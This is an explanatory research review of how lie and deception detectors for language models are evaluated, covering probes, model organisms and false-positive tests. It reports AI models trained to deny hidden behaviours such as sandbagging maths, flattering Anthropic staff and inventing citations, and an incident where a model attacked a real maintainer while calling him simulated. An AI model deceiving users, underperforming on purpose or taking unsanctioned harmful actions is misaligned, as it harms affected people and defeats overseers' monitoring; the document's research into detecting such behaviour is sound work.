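The label "deceptive" is right if the model still believed Canberra was the capital when it wrote "Sydney" and meant its answer seriously. But the model might have been unsure and guessed correctly the first time. A long prompt full of Sydney hotels might have confused it, or it might have thought the customer was asking where to fly. If the prompt described Sydney as "the capital", the model may have accepted this as new information, much as Gemini seems to have accepted that it was Qwen. And if the model treated the exchange as a sketch about a dishonest travel agent, it knowingly wrote something false without trying to mislead anyone.

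Researchers can filter out most lucky guesses by asking the neutral question several times. Suppose a model reliably knows the answers to 80 of 100 test questions and guesses on the other 20, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Under pressure, it lies on 8 of the 80, and its guesses are unaffected. If the researcher asks each question once in a neutral setting and keeps those the model answers correctly, all 80 and about 10 of the 20 remain. Under pressure, the model will get about 5 of those 10 wrong by chance, so the researcher will count about 13 apparent lies, of which about 5 are wrong guesses. If the researcher instead asks five times and keeps only the questions the model gets right every time, the expected number of wrong guesses counted as lies falls to about 0.3.

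Neutral questions can't rule out that the other prompt changes the model's belief, because the change would appear only under that prompt. Asking under that prompt doesn't help much either, since a model keeping up a lie would lie again. Researchers therefore have to assume that the belief carries over from one context to the other. Some count a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, as von Klinski and colleagues do when they compare a character's claims with what the ordinary assistant would say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies. Their definition better suits the aim of finding a trace of the lie in the activations, but it is harder to verify.

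Their test set, Varied Deception, applies the procedure to trivia questions and contains about 5,000 examples. An AI model first removed questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, and the researchers kept only those that the model under study answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked the model each question twice, once with one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty and once with one of 64 that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the prompts for lying also tell the model to stick to its story if challenged. Cooney and colleagues accept that some role-play prompts may have changed the model's belief, so they use the set mainly to compare detectors with one another. The same doubt applies to other collections of prompted lies, including the 12 settings in which Anthropic elicited lies from open-weight models.

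### Trained liars with verified beliefs

Lies that a model is prompted to tell may differ from those of a model that learned in training to hide something, which is the more worrying case. Researchers study this second case with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words without drawing on any belief about the sky.

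Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The builders had mostly designed these models for auditing exercises, which require only that the behaviour occurs. Many of the models are also based on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Even without special training, it reported hidden goals and similar misbehaviour on 17–27% of yes-or-no questions. A detector may therefore fail on these model organisms because it cannot detect lies or because the models are not lying.

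Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The organisms show seven types of hidden behaviour:

- avoiding or reframing requests that could increase animal suffering
- giving uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic
- inventing academic citations on AI safety
- subtly promoting itself over competing models
- believing that the user is female
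- believing that the user is male
- underperforming on maths questions in English but not in other languages

Each organism reasons openly about its secret in its chain of thought but denies it in the answer. To train this behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it and generated about 2,000 questions for each organism. They recorded the base model's reasoning and answers under the prompt, had another AI model make small corrections, and then trained the base model on the corrected responses with the prompt removed.

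They then discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. But because the training data included the reasoning, the model might have learned to write "the user is female" as a reflex, just as it might have learned the denial. So they also tested whether the belief affected tasks outside the training data. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The model that believed the user was female chose the feminine endings, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

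On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. In an earlier set of gender organisms, the one trained to believe that the user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including some disguised as interview puzzles. Rates below 100% are unsurprising, because a model can often complete such a task without using the belief. Cooney and colleagues report these tests only for the gender and maths organisms, so the evidence of belief for the other seven models is their reasoning.

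Even when researchers have verified that a model knows what it denies, the denial may not be tactical. The gender organism writes in its reasoning that it should deny what it knows, and it does so because it was trained to. It is lying by the definition Cooney and colleagues use, because it states something it believes is false. But there is little sign that it aims to misinform the user or would act differently if the user already knew the truth.

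### How detectors did on the two kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- The chain-of-thought judge is another AI model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the reasoning and the answer, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe works much like the one that Natarajan and colleagues build on, with training on short statements under honest and deceptive system prompts.
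- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the yes or no with which the model answers the question of whether it just lied. Its training data includes models that confess and models that double down.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and looks at how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5. For the last three detectors, they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

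All four detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models, in a comparison of 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cooney and colleagues see some evidence that models' internal representations of honesty become more accessible as capability grows. But cleaner labels could explain part of the trend. A weak model is more likely to have guessed when it answered correctly under the neutral prompt, so more of its apparent lies may be mistakes.

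The results on the trained organisms were much worse. The table compares them with the results on prompted lies by the models the organisms were made from.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
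| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance because the threshold chosen on ordinary responses no longer fell between the two groups. Someone with labelled examples from the organisms could set a better threshold, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret wouldn't have those examples.

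Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues gave the original system prompt for the gender secret to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did badly. Both seem unsuited to this kind of lie, whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

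The chain-of-thought judge did best on the organisms, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because it read the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, because proving that a model is lying requires first detecting its real belief by some other means. Every verified lie is therefore one that some method can already detect. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although a detector that picks up only a correlate of lying could still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

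### Testing whether a model thought it was fiction

If a model behaves badly because it takes a situation for fiction, convincing it that the situation is real should change its behaviour. AISI tested this after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during an AISI cybersecurity exercise. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and the model described the people it targeted as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

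In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had the model resume the task from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

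Once about four pieces of information had been added, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't fall, and it attacked in every sample even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm.

This is evidence against the excuse that the model thought it was all a game, but it doesn't refute it. We can say Mythos 5 knew the maintainer was real only if we assume that a belief it stated when questioned was also active during the task, and Smith and colleagues warn against assuming this. Mythos 5 sometimes still called the maintainer simulated despite the additions, and in the replays the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked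 in only 3 of 25 samples. The summary could therefore influence what it did, but a model may obey an instruction without believing that anyone real is at risk.

The model often had poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models made when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 types supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task.

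Motivated reasoning is a problem for anyone who takes labels from the chain of thought. If a model carries out an attack while describing the situation as a simulation, a labeller who accepted that description would label the attack as fiction, and a detector trained on that label would learn to ignore similar cases. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation this way.

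## How a probe learns a correlate instead of the concept

A probe can learn the wrong property even if every training label is correct. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare the problem to training an image classifier on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the background, and would then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

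"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" reports a similar failure in probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes, small neural networks that read late layers of LLaMA 30B, classified up to 83% of statements about science correctly after training only on other subjects. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53–60%.

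In affirmative sentences, truth tends to coincide with other properties. Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that one of these may be close association between the things a sentence names. Beijing and China are closely associated, so association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". Their probes generalised better when trained on statements together with their opposites. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found one direction that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences, and another along which true and false swap sides when the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the two directions, which is why it can fail on negated ones.

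A lie detector has the same problem if it is trained only on examples in which the model answers truthfully. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. They pointed out that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Probes in middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts, but results in later layers were less predictable.

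### A game with one secret bit

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

The model answers with a single letter, using a code the user supplies, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't learn the answer by learning a letter. Jayabahu records four labels for every trial. The table shows these labels for two trials that differ only in whether the user says "ally" or "rival".

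| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the model is supposed to report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The model's answer, translated back into a bit | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the secret bit, using only ally trials, and a colleague trains another on the same trials to predict the prescribed answer. The two labels are equal on every ally trial, so the training data are identical and both researchers get the same probe. They can't tell from these data whether it is a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

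The two names make opposite predictions on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the truth. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a secret bit of 1, and s₀ its score on one with a secret bit of 0. As a truth probe, it should give s₁ the higher score. As a prescribed-answer probe, it should give s₀ the higher score, because those are the trials on which the model is supposed to answer 1. Counting ties as half, the two AUROCs are:

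truth AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

prescribed-answer AUROC = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

When a trial with a bit of 1 is compared with a trial with a bit of 0, one score must be higher or the two must tie, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1. For example, if the trials with a bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4 and those with a bit of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9, the first group scores higher in one of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. This holds for any probe trained on ally trials, whatever happens inside the model. Jayabahu confirmed it in 751 measurements, which tests only whether the code is correct.

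Which of the two AUROCs will be high depends on the activations, not the algebra. In a toy example with invented numbers, each activation has two perpendicular components. The first is 1 if the secret bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. The second is 2 if the prescribed answer is 1 and −2 if it is 0. Difference in means gives the direction (1, 2) from the ally trials alone, but (1, 0) from all four kinds of trial, because the second component cancels out.

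| User | Secret bit | Activation | Score from the ally-trained probe | Score from the probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The ally-trained probe ranks the rival trials backwards because the prescribed answer has the larger component. If that component were 0.5 instead of 2, the same procedure would produce a probe that ranks them correctly.

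### Training on both contexts

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then trained logistic regression probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials across three training runs, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the secret bit was still readable from the same activations.

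The ally-trained probe failed only in the later layers. In all three runs, it still worked at layer 16 of 42, and in one run its AUROC had fallen to 0.008 by layer 27. In terms of the toy example, the prescribed answer may become more prominent as the model gets closer to producing it. Mallen and colleagues' results are similar, but neither experiment establishes the cause.

The next table gives final-layer results for a selection of models.

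| Model | How it came to lie | Rival trials answered falsely | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instructions | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another run | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
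| Mistral 7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models appear to lie to rivals only some of the time because they had learned to give rivals the same bit every time, and that bit is false about half the time. On these models, an ally-trained probe that followed the prescribed answer would have scored near 0, and one that followed the model's actual answer would have scored near 0.5. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 suggest that the probe mostly followed the truth in these models. The labels were equally ambiguous in every row, so ambiguous labels don't always produce a misleading probe.

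The comparison between the two kinds of training isn't entirely fair, because the probe trained on both contexts had 700 examples, against about 350 for the other, and also saw labelled rival trials. More ally trials alone seem unlikely to have closed the gap, because truth and the prescribed answer would have agreed on all of them. But Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

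The experiment also does not confirm that the second probe works in both contexts, because Jayabahu did not keep the probe's scores on held-out ally trials. In the final layer of four reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, so the second probe is not simply the first with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1.

A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. One prompt says that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. Other prompts use "more" instead of "fewer", so the model needs both the numbers and the rule to work out the bit.

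In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the probe trained on both contexts was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, while a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probe was not just reading a copied token. But in one such test the model lied in only 54.5% of trials with rivals and answered correctly in only 73.3% of trials with allies. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to make a model lie reliably about an inferred bit failed, so the most striking result still comes from a bit that the model could copy.

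Finally, a model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Jayabahu added the second probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations at one layer, at strengths up to 1.35 times the activations' typical length. At most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In the instructed Gemma, the ally-trained direction changed answers more than the second probe's direction did, even though it tracked the truth less accurately.

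### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts, or across versions of a model before and after training. They can train a new probe for each condition or use one probe for all of them. This choice can change the conclusion, because scores from separately trained probes may differ between conditions even if the model represents the truth in the same way.

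Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 system prompts that differed in how they told it to treat rivals. The mildest asked it to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strictest required it to lie on every request from a rival. The model's weights never changed, and in this version it answered with the bit itself instead of a letter. A single frozen probe, trained only on one reference prompt, scored AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 prompts' rival trials. Jayabahu also trained a new probe on each of those 14 prompts' ally trials, and these probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same prompts' rival trials. Without the frozen probe's results, the low scores would suggest that some prompts reverse the model's representation of truth.

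The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was widest for the strictest prompt. Both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed which to trust. Differences in how often the model lied don't explain why the refitted probes' scores varied so much across prompts. Under two of the prompts, the model lied on nearly the same share of rival trials (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

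A frozen probe isn't always a better choice than a refitted one. Jayabahu took a probe trained on both contexts with stated bits and applied it to the version with inferred bits. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma, while a probe refitted on inferred bits reached 1.000 by layer 24. The original probe therefore didn't transfer to the new task, even though the activations still contained the bit. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores. Neither score directly measures how much the activations change. The activations did change between the 15 prompts, with an additional difference on rival trials from layer 16 onwards.

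### When the label is the instruction

When a deception probe learns from responses to honest and dishonest instructions, the label records the instruction, which may not match whether the model lied. Suppose that the model lies in a share h of its answers under the honest instruction and a share d under the dishonest one, with equal numbers of each. The two labels agree when the model tells the truth under the first instruction or lies under the second:

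agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d]

In Jayabahu's game, Llama 3.1 8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time under an honest instruction and 68.8% under a dishonest one, so the instruction matched the model's behavior on 78.5% of trials. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B obeyed both instructions every time. Their obedience makes the labels look cleaner, but a probe that detects lies and one that detects the instruction would score the same on their data, because it has no trials where the instruction and the behavior differ.

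The standard probe tested by Natarajan and colleagues has a different problem, because the researchers supply the same statements as the model's responses under both instructions. If a share f of those statements is false, h and d both equal f, and the agreement is ½[(1 − f) + f] = 50%. The label is then unrelated to whether the statement is false, as the researchers intended. They want the probe to detect an intention to deceive, and they conclude that it does. But the only evidence of that intention in the training set is a prompt that asks for deception, so the probe may have learned to recognise the request instead.

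Jayabahu tested this possibility with prefilled responses that never mentioned the secret bit and so could not be lies. A probe still detected the dishonest instruction, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.95 on new trials and new wordings. When the model wrote its own answers, it sometimes told a rival the truth despite the instruction, so Jayabahu could check whether the probe ranked lies above truthful answers given under the same instruction. Only two of the five wordings produced enough lies and truthful answers for this check. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, using probes trained on different sets of wordings.

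A case from Natarajan and colleagues fits the same explanation. Their prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out or downplaying information. When an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the standard probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honesty as deception when the role calls for a lie, but a probe that reacts to the request for concealment would also flag this answer.

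Probes trained on instructions can still work well in other settings. Apollo Research, which developed the standard probe, reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for Llama 3.3 70B on tests that included concealed insider trading. In a passage that Jayabahu quotes, it also acknowledged that the probe partly responds to whether a scenario is related to deception. That response would raise the probe's score on a test set whose honest examples involve no temptation to deceive.

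Some datasets prevent a probe from using the instruction to predict the label. In DolusChat, one of the training sets described by von Klinski and colleagues, a truthful and a dishonest reply follow the same system prompt and user message. But the truthful reply repeats information from the system prompt, while the dishonest one contradicts it. A probe could learn to detect the contradiction, and would then flag an assistant that honestly corrects a mistake in its prompt. Removing one correlate often leaves another, such as how probable the text is, what a character believes or whether the answer complies with a request.

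### Interpreting a score below chance

Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on the part of MASK that tests known facts. Such a score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In Jayabahu's game, one probe scored 0.006 on activations from which another probe could read the secret bit perfectly. The game doesn't show that aliasing caused the result on MASK, where the labels and answers are much less tidy.

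An AUROC far below 0.5 shows that the probe's score is related to the label, provided there are enough examples to rule out chance. Reversing every score turns an AUROC of 0.006 into 0.994. But this doesn't fix the probe, because in the game the reversed probe would rank the rival trials almost perfectly and the ally trials backwards.

*Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes*, a 2026 forum post, trained probes for five small models on deceptive role-play and tested them on sandbagging. Their AUROCs were between 0.157 and 0.273, and reversing the scores raised them to about 0.73–0.84. Deciding whether to reverse a probe's scores requires labelled examples from the new situation. The role-play examples were free dialogue and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned style or format, though the experiment did not identify the cause.

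An AUROC moderately below 0.5 may not be stable. For a Qwen 2.5 7B model instructed to lie, Jayabahu obtained AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 from three runs that differed only in random seed.

To find out whether the truth is still readable, a researcher can train a new probe on labelled examples from the situation in which the model lies. Success on held-out examples shows that the information is there, but there may be no labelled examples to train on if nobody has yet caught the model lying. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information could be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model may never have worked out the answer. In two tests with inferred bits, Llama 3.1 8B gave allies the right answer only about half the time, and probes trained on both contexts reached only 0.872 and 0.958.

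## Deception versus fiction, sarcasm and quotation

Stories, jokes and translations contain many false sentences that deceive nobody. A deception probe should not flag them, but tests since 2024 have found that several well-known probes do.

### An early honesty probe that flagged stories

One of the first such tests was Levy's 2024 analysis, which Natarajan and colleagues cite. Levy built an honesty probe for Mistral-7B from pairs of short factual statements, one produced under an instruction to be honest and the other under an instruction to be dishonest. The probe used the direction along which the differences between paired activations varied most. Levy then had GPT-4 write several kinds of request and scored Mistral's answers to them.

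The probe was good at recognising lies that Mistral told on request. On a scale where 1 is complete honesty, about three quarters of the tokens in facts scored above 0.8, and about three quarters of those in lies scored below 0.1. When asked to fabricate something about Shakespeare, Mistral truthfully described his influence on literature, and the probe scored this answer as honest. So in that case at least, the probe was not just reacting to a request for a lie. It also flagged made-up details, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion".

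The probe did much worse on harmless text. Levy compared 20 requests for fiction with 20 requests for factual writing, and the fiction scored as far more dishonest. That is understandable, since fiction and lies are both made up. But the probe also reacted to correct code and arithmetic. A program that prints "do as i say" triggered it more than one that prints "hello world", and subtracting 3 from 10 "qubiots" triggered it more than the same subtraction with dollars. The probe was trained only on factual statements, so nothing in its training determined how it should score a story or a program.

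Quotation was also a problem. When Mistral described a popular misconception in order to correct it, the scores were low at first and rose once the model stated the facts.

Levy tried to repair the probe by adding training pairs of a lie and a passage of fiction, with the fiction labelled as honest. Neither the original method nor difference in means could learn from both the old and new pairs. Levy suspected that the many superficial differences between stories and lies obscured the difference between facts and lies. Logistic regression did learn from both, and the new probe stopped flagging stories while still flagging requested lies. However, it also still flagged correct code and reasoning. The training and test stories came from the same kind of GPT-4 prompt, so the repair may not work even on other kinds of fiction.

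The results also depended on the model. A probe for Phi-3 hardly reacted to fiction or code, but it also missed invented answers that the Mistral probe caught.

### Two probes for strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested whether equally simple methods could detect deception by a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in more realistic situations, including concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

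They compared two sets of training data. The first, Instructed-Pairs, is used to train the standard deception probe and contains factual statements under honest and dishonest instructions. The second, Roleplaying, contains short scenes in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. In one scene, an athlete has a swollen ankle, scouts are coming to the next game, and the coach allows only healthy players on the field. When the coach asks about the ankle, the model answers as the athlete, "It's 100% better, Coach."

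The main probe, trained on instructed pairs, achieved the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 mentioned earlier. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

This detection rate is less reliable than the AUROCs because Cooney and colleagues found that the released code does not calculate the threshold as described. Each chat response should be scored by averaging its token scores, and the threshold should be the score that only 1% of responses exceed. The code instead pools the tokens from all the responses and takes the score that 1% of tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

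Pooling can set the threshold too low. Suppose that 95 of 100 chat responses are 200 tokens long, with every token scoring below 1, and the other five are four tokens long, with every token scoring 3. The short responses contribute 20 of the 19,020 tokens, so the threshold that 1% of tokens exceed is below 1. The detector therefore flags all five short responses, giving a false positive rate of at least 5%. A threshold that flagged at most 1% of responses would have to be much higher and would miss more lies, but the AUROCs would be the same.

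### Why unrelated chat is an easy control

The control responses came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of the study, notes that the probe fired far less on these responses, so the researchers suspect that the probe partly detects text related to deception.

A probe that detected only whether a conversation involves temptation, secrets or rule-breaking could catch most deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate on chat, because it would flag nearly every insider-trading scenario and almost no recipes or holiday plans. But it would also flag a trader who admits everything. Apollo Research lists honest confessions of earlier deception among the main probe's common false alarms.

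The AUROCs are better evidence because they compare deceptive responses with honest ones from the evaluation datasets, and a probe that detects only the topic should do poorly when both kinds come from similar scenarios. But honest responses don't control for fiction, since a probe that detected any knowing falsehood could separate them perfectly from deceptive ones and still flag acting and fiction as deception.

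A probe can also have a low average rate of false alarms but a high rate on one kind of text. If one chat response in a hundred were a story, a probe could flag every story and nothing else and still meet the 1% limit. Similarly, we cannot tell from a false alarm rate on the neutral turns in *AgentDecept* how often the probe would flag a harmless falsehood.

The choice of probe also affects which control responses are easy to tell apart from deceptive ones. According to Apollo Research, the probe trained on role-play separated deceptive responses well from honest ones but not from ordinary chat. Another probe, which reads the activations after researchers append the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", separated deceptive responses from chat almost perfectly.

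### Sarcasm, games and recitals

Neither the chat responses nor the honest ones test whether a probe ignores falsehoods that everyone involved recognises. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this on the two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts that lead the model to say something false, or to repeat someone else's lie, without trying to fool the user. All of these responses count as honest, so any that a probe flags as deceptive is a false positive.

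Some of the prompts adapt the instructed pairs. They ask the model to complete a sentence that begins, for example, with "The Eiffel Tower", either sarcastically, with a wrong answer as part of a game, or from the view of a character who knows little about the subject. In the game, the model wrote that the tower is a trellis for flamenco-dancing vines. Other prompts ask the model to take lies from the role-play data and recite them as an actor, paraphrase them or translate them into Spanish.

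The table shows the false positive rates. Ranges apply to several sets together.

| Test set | Task | Probe trained on instructed pairs | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Complete a fact with heavy irony | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Complete a fact wrongly, as a game | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speak a character's lie as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% | 87–100% |
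| Counterfactual | Not described | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | Complete a fact as a 14th-century farmer would | 4% | 96% |
| Alien | Complete a fact as a newcomer to Earth | Under 36% | Under 36% |
| Paraphrase | Reword a character's lie | Under 36% | Under 36% |
| Translation | Translate a character's lie into Spanish | Under 36% | Under 36% |

The role-play probe had the higher rate on every set. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes don't detect an intention to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to role-play, to false information or to text related to deception.

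Rates this high would overwhelm a monitoring system. Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, including 100 lies and 10,000 harmless falsehoods in games, jokes and scripts. A probe that catches 95 of the lies and flags 1% of everything else raises about 1,100 alarms, and roughly one in 12 is for a lie. If it instead flags 87% of the harmless falsehoods, it raises about 9,700 alarms, and only about one in 100 is for a lie.

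Gupta and colleagues don't state what threshold they used, which makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. This matters most for the role-play probe, which doesn't separate deception from ordinary chat and so might also flag plain answers at that threshold. The differences between sets are more informative. Neither probe flags everything, since both had rates under 36% on three of the sets.

The recitals reuse responses labelled as deceptive in the role-play data, so the role-play probe may also have flagged them because it was trained on the same lines. This can't explain why the other probe flagged them, since it was trained only on instructed pairs.

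### What the differences between the sets suggest

The probe trained on instructed pairs flagged only 4% of the medieval peasant set. In the published example, the peasant says that the human eye can see evil spirits, a false claim made in character. Neither role-play nor false content is therefore enough to trigger this probe.

The prompts may explain more. The published prompts for sarcasm, the game and the recital all signal that what follows is insincere or untrue, and the recital prompt calls the line a "fabricated excuse". The peasant prompt instead asks the farmer to complete the statement "based on what you believe". The probe's training data allowed it to learn to recognise instructions to be dishonest, and a probe that had done so might flag the first three prompts but not the fourth. Gupta and colleagues did not vary these instructions separately, so this is only a possible explanation.

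The alien set is a weaker test than it looks. In the published example, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country on Earth. If many of the aliens' statements were true, a probe for false statements would also flag few responses in this set.

The low rates for paraphrase and translation may not mean that the probes recognise quotation either. In the published paraphrase, the model introduces the athlete's lie with a short phrase and ends by explaining what it changed. These additions make up about 45% of the paraphrase's words. The example translation ends with a similar explanation, while the recital consists of the lie alone.

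Both probes average their scores over the whole response, so the explanations can dilute the score of the lie. Suppose that tokens in the lie score 2, tokens in the explanation score −1, and the threshold is 1. The recital scores 2 and triggers an alarm. If 45% of the tokens in a paraphrase belong to the explanation, it scores

0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65

and doesn't trigger an alarm, even though the probe treats the words of the lie in exactly the same way. Scoring only the quoted words would show whether this happened.

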